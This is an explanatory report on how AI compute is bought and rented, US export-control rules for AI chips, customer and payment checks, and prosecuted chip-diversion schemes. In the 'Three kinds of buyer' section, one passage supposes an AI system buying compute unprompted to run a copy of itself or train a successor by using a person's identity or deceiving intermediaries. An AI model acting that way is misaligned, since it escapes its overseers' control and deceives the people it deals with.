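# Export controls, customer checks and financial monitoring of AI compute purchases

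## What does buying AI compute involve, and where can a purchase be stopped?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. A developer can buy accelerators or rent time on them in someone else's data center. Governments restrict who may do either, and the restrictions are mainly American because the chips depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods need a license, for whom and for what use. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended the EAR to foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Outside export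 law, sellers check who their customers are, and banks monitor payments.

### One order, from design to tenant

An order for 125 servers with eight accelerators each, or 1,000 chips in all, begins with a designer such as Nvidia, which owns the chip's design and leaves the manufacturing to others. Nvidia knows its direct customers. *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, lists distributors, server manufacturers, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators among them. Nvidia knows less about who ends up with the chips. For its fiscal year 2026, it could only estimate that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. An investigator can't use that estimate to find out where 1,000 particular chips went.

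A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry holds the design data, the designer's name and the number of wafers it delivered, but has little reason to know who will buy the finished product. Its records are more useful against another kind of evasion, in which a barred company designs its own accelerator and orders it through an intermediary. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added duties for foundries and packagers. They must presume that a designer's advanced logic chips are controlled data center chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final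 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The packager joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does much of this work too. Its packaging process for AI chips is called CoWoS, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a market note from the research firm IDC, put the company's capacity target for it at 125,000 wafers a month. A packager knows how many working chips came out of the wafers, and an auditor could compare that total with later sales.

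Next, a server maker mounts the accelerators in a chassis with ordinary processors and network cards, and records which serial numbers went into which machine, who ordered it and where it shipped. A distributor or reseller may then handle the sale and keep the invoice, the export classification and shipping papers that name the ultimate consignee, the party that is supposed to receive and use the goods. Much of this information comes from the buyer's own declarations. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes cases that US prosecutors brought in 2025, in which defendants allegedly named freight forwarders as ultimate consignees and labelled chips as "adapters".

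The data center operator knows how much power, cooling and floor space it has, which customers have contracts and, if it keeps logs, who connected, when and from where. Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to check whether the building suits the order. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so 125 of them need well over a megawatt, and a site without that supply is unlikely to be their real destination. The tenant who rents the machines is the last party in the chain and the only one who knows for certain what the chips compute. Some tenants resell their capacity.

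The November 2026 rule brings some of these scattered records together. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS now expects a chip seller to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether companies from China or other restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply the information, the seller has a red flag to resolve before shipping the chips.

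### Renting instead of buying

A developer who rents chips skips every step of this chain except the last. They open an account, upload code and data, and download the result. Lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware, software or technology. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as useful to a company as one trained on its own chips in Shenzhen, so restricting only buying or only renting sends companies to the other option.

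American law long treated buying chips and renting computing capacity differently. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, though WilmerHale says the position of Chinese companies renting in third countries was "less settled". BIS (2026) gave this gap as its reason for the November rule, which is meant to stop companies from using data centers abroad to get around the limits on shipping chips.

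Renting can only partly substitute for buying. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts the wait for purchased hardware at 6 to 12 months, whereas a tenant can in principle start the same day. But on-demand capacity had sold out across all chip types by early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and a large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network, which few providers hold in reserve. Renting also gives the authorities a second chance to intervene, because a provider can close a tenant's account in the middle of a job, while a buyer keeps the chips after the sale.

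### Licenses, customer checks and payment monitoring

An exporter that needs a license must get it before shipping. BIS decides whether to grant it based on the chip's classification, the destination, the end user and the declared use, and can attach conditions. For example, under its January 2026 rule for certain chips bound for China, as printed in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own users to prevent unauthorized remote access. But officials learn nothing through licensing about a transaction if nobody applies, and after delivery they depend on inspections and reports from the parties.

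Before a sale, the seller, cloud provider or bank can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. A careful check can expose a company with no trading history or no building to put servers in. It is much less likely to catch a straw buyer (someone who buys in their own name for somebody else) who has genuine papers and a plausible business. Checking also ends with the sale unless the contract allows later audits.

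How well companies perform these checks depends on the penalties for neglecting them. Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an opinion essay, contrasts chip firms with large banks, whose compliance staff often number in the thousands. It compares the almost $2 billion that TD Bank paid over weak money-laundering controls with a $95 million penalty for Cadence, a maker of chip design software that had broken export rules. A twentyfold difference in penalties would explain a large difference in effort, though two cases are weak evidence about a whole industry.

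In payment monitoring, banks and payment companies look for suspicious patterns during and after payment. In the United States, a bank that suspects a crime must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank sees the payer, payee, amount and date, and can compare them with the customer's history. The law firm Morrison Foerster singles out payers who do not match the consignee on the shipping papers, and young companies that begin making large cross-border payments shortly after a new export control. The bank does not see the goods, so without an invoice it cannot tell a transfer for servers from one for machine tools. A report may also reach investigators only after the chips have left the country.

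### Why concentration makes a chokepoint

All of these checks work better at chokepoints, the steps that few parties can perform. If one company sells most of the world's accelerators, an obligation on that company covers most orders. But if there are several hundred resellers, a buyer turned away by one can try another. The AI supply chain has at least two strong chokepoints and a weaker third.

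Nvidia controls over 80% of the accelerator market, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a buyer who wants to own hardware, because Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centers.

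A supplier like Nvidia can also impose its own terms. Nvidia has asked data center and cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Sales staff made the request orally, and it covers only future contracts.

TSMC took 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures combine old and new processes, and TSMC's share is very likely higher for the advanced processes that accelerators depend on. But TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

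The cloud is the weaker chokepoint. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But they use much of it themselves. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports Synergy Research's finding that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but this includes storage and ordinary computing. Neither figure covers rented accelerators alone, and newer sales data suggest that AI compute is becoming less concentrated. NVIDIA's *Revenue by Market Platform* shows the largest cloud companies' share of its data center revenue falling from 68% in the quarter to January 2026 to 55% in the quarter to July. The remainder, $40.3 billion in the later quarter, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings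 Call* (2026), NVIDIA said it expected its "neocloud" partners, young providers that specialise in AI chips, to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity to 8 within the year. Customer checks have to cover each of these providers too.

### Three kinds of buyer

A "barred" company is one that needs a license because of where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, though BIS can still grant the license. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement covers any company with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever it operates. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A barred company often has staff, revenue and a public name, but it has to hide its link to the order. It needs thousands or tens of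 thousands of accelerators to train a competitive large model. Ten thousand H100s would be only about 0.05% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

A criminal has to hide their identity and often the origin of their money, but needs relatively little hardware. A single H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a medium-sized, freely downloadable model that writes fraudulent messages or malicious code. A server with eight H100s can run a much larger model. Export licensing does little to stop these buyers, because a fraudster in Ohio can rent a chip in Virginia without exporting anything.

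The remaining case is an AI system that no person or company has instructed to make the purchase. It would need between one chip and a few servers to run a copy of itself, depending on its size, and far more to train a successor. It has no passport, registered company or bank account in its own name, so it would have to use a person's identity, deceive or pay someone to act for it, or find a provider that requires only payment.

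### What the compute costs

Prices for the same chip vary widely. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, and GMI Cloud quotes $200,000 to $320,000 for a server of eight. Both companies sell rentals, so they benefit if ownership looks expensive. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rental transactions stood at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October, and gives a median advertised price of $3.53. Amazon charges $5.97 for prepaid blocks, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so price alone draws many tenants to smaller providers.

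The table uses the server prices and the transaction rate, and assumes that the tenant runs the chips around the clock. The purchase price does not include buildings, electricity or networking between servers.

| H100 accelerators | Purchase | Rent, 30 days | Rent, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $200,000–320,000 | $15,800 | $192,000 |
| 1,000 | $25–40 million | $2.0 million | $24 million |
| 10,000 | $250–400 million | $19.7 million | $240 million |

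Newer chips cost more. The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, renting 10,000 of them for 30 days would cost $78 million. Buyers in China also pay more for the hardware. The Financial Times report put the price of a B300 system at about $600,000 on the international market and 18.5 million yuan in China, more than four times as much at the exchange rate IT之家 gives.

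The smallest purchase in the table, at $15,800 a month, is ordinary for a small software company. No bank would question it, and the provider's check at sign-up is almost the only obstacle for a criminal or an AI system. An order for 1,000 chips is conspicuous to a small reseller and its bank, but it is less than 0.05% of the $89 billion in revenue that Nvidia's data center business made in a single quarter. An order for 10,000 chips is hard to hide from anyone, because few sellers can deliver that many and few buildings can power them. A barred company therefore has good reason to split a large order among several front companies, so that each purchase attracts less notice.

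Legal thresholds have the same effect on renting. The November 2026 rule applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides barred companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. Renting 750 H100s at October's transaction price costs about $1.5 million a month.

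## Which AI chips need an export license?

Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a license to send an H100 to China, to a Malaysian company in Johor or to a Chinese company's office in London. The same chip can normally go to a German university without one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set separate license requirements based on the chip, the country, the buyer and the use, and the exporter needs a license if any one of them applies to the sale.

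### The tests, in order

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has taken the order for 125 servers described above and will deliver them to a data center in Malaysia. It first has to classify the servers. BIS assigns controlled goods an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Accelerators above certain performance thresholds fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products are classified mainly under another ECCN, for instance because they also encrypt data, and these carry the suffix ".z" if they reach the same performance. A chip below every threshold usually needs no license for export to an ordinary commercial buyer, even in China.

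The next test is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, including D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners. The most powerful chips need a license for any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. The November rule added Malaysia and four other countries, and the United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Group membership changes with foreign policy. For example, BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 in February, after the White House lifted the arms embargo. D:5 now has 22 members, according to a TechCrunch count in The Vanguard USA.

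The server maker then has to check where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, are headquartered, because a sale to a barred company needs a license wherever the servers go. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that this test covers any shipment "for" such a company, including one where the company pays through an intermediary or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS added that the test "is not, and has never been" narrower, and advised companies that had read it more narrowly to report their violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data center projects "contestable". A supplier that followed the narrower reading for three years could now face penalties for sales it thought were legal.

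The Entity List names individual companies, institutes and people that may need a license even for goods that others can buy freely. In September 2025, BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS (2025) then suspended this extension for a year, to 9 November 2026, and left open whether it would prolong the suspension. Without the extension, the list alone does not stop a listed company from buying through a new subsidiary with a different name.

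The last tests concern the end use and what the exporter knows about it. Chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons need a license even for countries that the destination test does not restrict. Since November the same has applied to chips for a data center that exceeds the threshold for renting to barred companies. These end-use controls depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which the EAR define to include awareness that the prohibited end use is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness if the exporter deliberately ignores known facts or avoids learning them. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to make exporters more alert to illegal schemes, and WorldECR (2025) counted eleven behavioural red flags in it.

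### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and the servers in this example never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip whose performance puts it in ECCN 3A090 is subject to the EAR if a foreign factory made it using certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of such technology or software. This is true even if no American handled the chip. Leading chip factories use American machines, and chip designers use American design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced accelerator sold outside China. It would not cover a chip that a Chinese company designed and made entirely with its own tools.

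If a chip is "subject to the EAR," the license tests apply to its sale, but the sale may not need a license. National Law Review notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip remains subject to the EAR even inside a foreign-made board or server. Otherwise a company could put an American-designed chip in a Taiwanese chassis and ship it as a Taiwanese product.

BIS introduced this version of the rule for advanced chips in October 2022 and has widened it since. A related version applies to certain parties on the Entity List. BIS applied it to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, when it listed them in October 2023. Foundries then needed a BIS license to send these companies the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and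 Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that in December 2024 BIS added two more foreign direct product rules and a new control, 3A090.c, on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that packagers join to an accelerator's processor.

### How powerful is too powerful?

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. In such an operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers usually count that as two operations, so the formula contains a 2, and anyone working from a data sheet can leave it out and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

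1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision. It uses the speed for dense matrices, not the figure about twice as high that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The 1,000 chips in the example have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

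The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the processor's die area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Without this measure, a buyer could avoid a limit on TPP by linking many small but efficient chips.

BIS set the current thresholds in October 2023. A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph, if it has

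- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Neither paragraph covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. The values below are calculated from the published speeds and approximate die areas of four Nvidia data center chips.

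| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |

The L4 is a small card with an eighth of the H100's processing power, and it falls under the stricter paragraph only because of its density. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its TPP is 32 points below the lower limit. But BIS can also require a license for a chip below the thresholds by informing the company directly, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one to sell the H20 to China.

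### From 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

BIS changed its thresholds because companies designed products around the first ones. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it combined a high processing speed with a fast connection to other chips. In response, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. A year later, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters could ship after notifying the government.

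Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries. BIS therefore extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also introduced the headquarters test to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the requirement by ordering through subsidiaries abroad. Exporters could expect BIS to approve licenses for most of the added countries but refuse them for China.

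In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the tiers as exemption, presumed approval and, for China among others, presumed denial. The rule also covered the weights of certain unpublished AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025 (JD Supra, 2025), but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The foundry due-diligence rule, which BIS issued in the same week of January, stayed in force.

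The announcement also left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. According to BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026, the Diffusion Rule had moved that test, for the most powerful chips, from an older section of the EAR into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that the guidance addressed this confusion by confirming that the test still applied. The confirmation came a year late, and one industry source cited in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) put the number of chips exported in the meantime in the hundreds of thousands. That is a single anonymous estimate, but the gap lasted long enough for a large company to equip several data centers abroad.

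### H200-class chips for China

BIS reviews a license application under one of three policies. Under a presumption of approval it grants the license unless there is a reason to refuse, under a presumption of denial it refuses unless there is a reason to grant, and under case-by-case review it favours neither outcome. Until January 2026, applications to send powerful AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review, provided that they were already on sale in the United States and that the exporter meets these conditions:

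- **Performance.** The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- **American supply.** The exports will not delay orders from US customers, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume.** The exports stay within the cap of 50% of US shipments. BIS counts both in TPP, from the product's first US sale to the date of the application.
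- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States checks every shipment there before it leaves. The laboratory chooses a sample and does not have to test each chip.
- **Use.** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes.
- **Checks by the recipient.** The recipient describes its physical security and its KYC procedures for remote users. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the license does not cover.

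The performance limits closely fit two products. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just inside both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

The conditions protect American buyers at least as much as they restrict the Chinese military. The volume allowance stops growing if US customers switch from the H200 to newer chips. Testing in the United States can show that a chip is more powerful than its paperwork states, but not what happens to the chip in China. BIS relies on the recipient in China for that, and the recipient has to screen its own customers on behalf of the US government.

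The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so the seller has to bring it into the United States first to qualify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips within the same performance limits.

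The January rule also treated Chinese companies better at home than abroad. A company could seek case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Singapore faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop companies from hiding purchases in third countries, but less if it is to limit their total computing power. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the policy since November as case-by-case for companies headquartered in China too, which would remove the difference if it extends to their foreign subsidiaries.

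### Country licenses since November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. BIS says the new rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation. BIS kept one important part of the old framework, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It narrowed the license requirement back to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but added countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

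| Where the chips go | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | Case by case for H200-class chips that meet the January conditions, otherwise presumed denial |
| Other D:5 countries | Presumed denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries | Presumed approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Case by case, no license for US-headquartered buyers |
| United Arab Emirates | Presumed approval, no license for approved buyers |
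| Most other countries | No license because of the destination |

For Malaysia and the other four countries, BIS considers American security interests, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Vanguard USA reports that the department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Malaysia was listed even though it had earlier tried to show good faith with controls of its own. *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (The Japan Times, 2025) reports that since July 2025, anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit and has had to give 30 days' notice.

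No country license is needed if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must still report its shipments by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the classification, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. In the example, the server maker can therefore ship all 125 servers and report them afterwards if an American cloud company owns the data center, but must apply for a license and wait if a Malaysian company owns it.

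This exception gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. It also gives BIS regular data on where chips go, which it would not otherwise receive for sales without a license. But a company's nationality is only a rough guide to the risk of diversion, because an American owner can also have Chinese tenants. Even under the exception, the headquarters test and the control on data centers apply, and the server maker has to ask who will use the machines.

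The United Arab Emirates has separate terms under a July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which moved the country into group A:5. The usual destination test would no longer have applied there, but BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips. It exempted only sales in which every recipient and end user is on an approved list or is part of the UAE government, not counting government-owned companies. The list includes certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati AI companies that must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to stay on it.

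The November rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Goods already in transit when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. BIS did not have to consult anyone beforehand, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual rulemaking procedure. The act also excludes the ordinary route for challenging a regulation in court, so a company that wants to sue has to make a harder argument, such as that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

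### Designers and foundries

When a barred company orders a chip of its own design through an intermediary, the foundry may see only the design, a company name and a claim that the chip is for cars or phones. The January 2025 due-diligence rule therefore requires the foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled.

Foundries and packagers could overcome this presumption in several ways. The designer could be "approved", meaning that a government committee had examined and listed it, or "authorized", a provisional status for designers that meet set criteria. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packager could attest to the properties of the finished chip, for example that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading accelerator. The November rule closed the two attestation routes for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, groups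 D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five newly controlled countries. These designers now generally need to be approved or authorized. National Law Review advises foundries to check location and parent separately, because either one triggers the restriction.

The rule also requires a license for some transfers regardless of destination. If a chip falls under 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry or packager needs a license to transfer it, even to a customer in a country that otherwise needs none. The destination test was meant to address risk from the recipient. The new requirement also addresses the risk that the designer may be a front and that a harmless delivery address may hide who ordered the chip.

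Some of the burden will fall on honest designers. According to Holland & Knight, only companies headquartered in groups A:1 or A:5 or in Taiwan can be authorized, which excludes Israel and its substantial chip design industry. An Israeli designer of powerful accelerators without approved status faces immediate disruption. Approval also takes time. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the application deadline from April to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed longer to process applications. An eligible designer that applies by then can count as authorized for another 180 days while it waits for a decision.

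## How have restricted chips been diverted, and how was it discovered?

In most chip cases brought since 2025, US prosecutors describe a similar scheme. A buyer with acceptable papers orders servers for delivery in the United States or in a country to which exports need no license, and the servers end up in China. The cases differ in which check the buyer had to get past and how investigators found out.

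The cases also differ in how much prosecutors have proved. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement and an indictment is a grand jury's formal accusation, so both contain only allegations. A guilty plea is a conviction, but only of the person who enters it.

| Case | Period | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive |
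| Gatekeeper: Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | $160.8 million bought or attempted, about $50 million delivered to China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |
| Gatekeeper: New Jersey warehouse | Until May 2025 | About $30 million detained | Yuan and Gong charged |
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | Over $300 million allegedly diverted | Lui charged |
| Megaspeed | 2023–2025 | At least $4.6 billion imported, any diverted amount unknown | Under criminal investigation |

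### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often delivered the servers through Taiwan, and the Southeast Asian company then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

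The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports, such as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, tend to give that whole amount as the value of the diversion. Prosecutors give a figure for servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, alleging that at least $510 million worth arrived in those weeks. At the prices given earlier, that would buy 850 to 2,500 eight-chip servers, depending on the model.

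According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the customer had enough data center space for everything it was buying. By the time of an audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly gone to China and non-working replicas stood in their place in a rented warehouse.

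As prosecutors describe it, the audit checked little more than whether boxes with the right labels were in the warehouse. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. Finding the machines in storage was also a warning sign, because a company that has just paid hundreds of millions of dollars for scarce chips has little reason not to use them. The larger weakness was that the compliance team answered to a company in which one of the suspects sat on the board and was responsible for winning business.

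In December 2025, the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for the visit, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing so. The Department of Justice did not say in its announcement whether the replicas deceived the inspector or what first exposed the scheme.

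Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The Tom's Hardware article *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he reached an agreement with prosecutors, that the details of any cooperation are not public, and that a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. Tom's Hardware also identifies the Southeast Asian customer as a Thai company that delivered servers to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The Department of Justice named neither company when it announced the charges.

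Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive said the three men had deceived the company too. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover Liaw, because the company had already cut ties with him.

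### False labels and blank forms

On 8 December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, which they said had produced the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu founded the company in 2014 but left it inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The first deal was worth $10.8 million.

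Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without the proper licenses. Such an acknowledgment protects a supplier's legal position but gives it no information about the buyer. A visit to the buyer's premises would have been more useful, because Hao Global operated from a vacant office suite. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei calls Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", funded by more than $50 million in transfers tied to China.

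The $160 million in that headline is the value of what Hsu bought or tried to buy. He paid for $53 million worth, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, some of it through Singapore and Malaysia. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, but Hsu kept buying until May. His sentencing was due on 18 February 2026.

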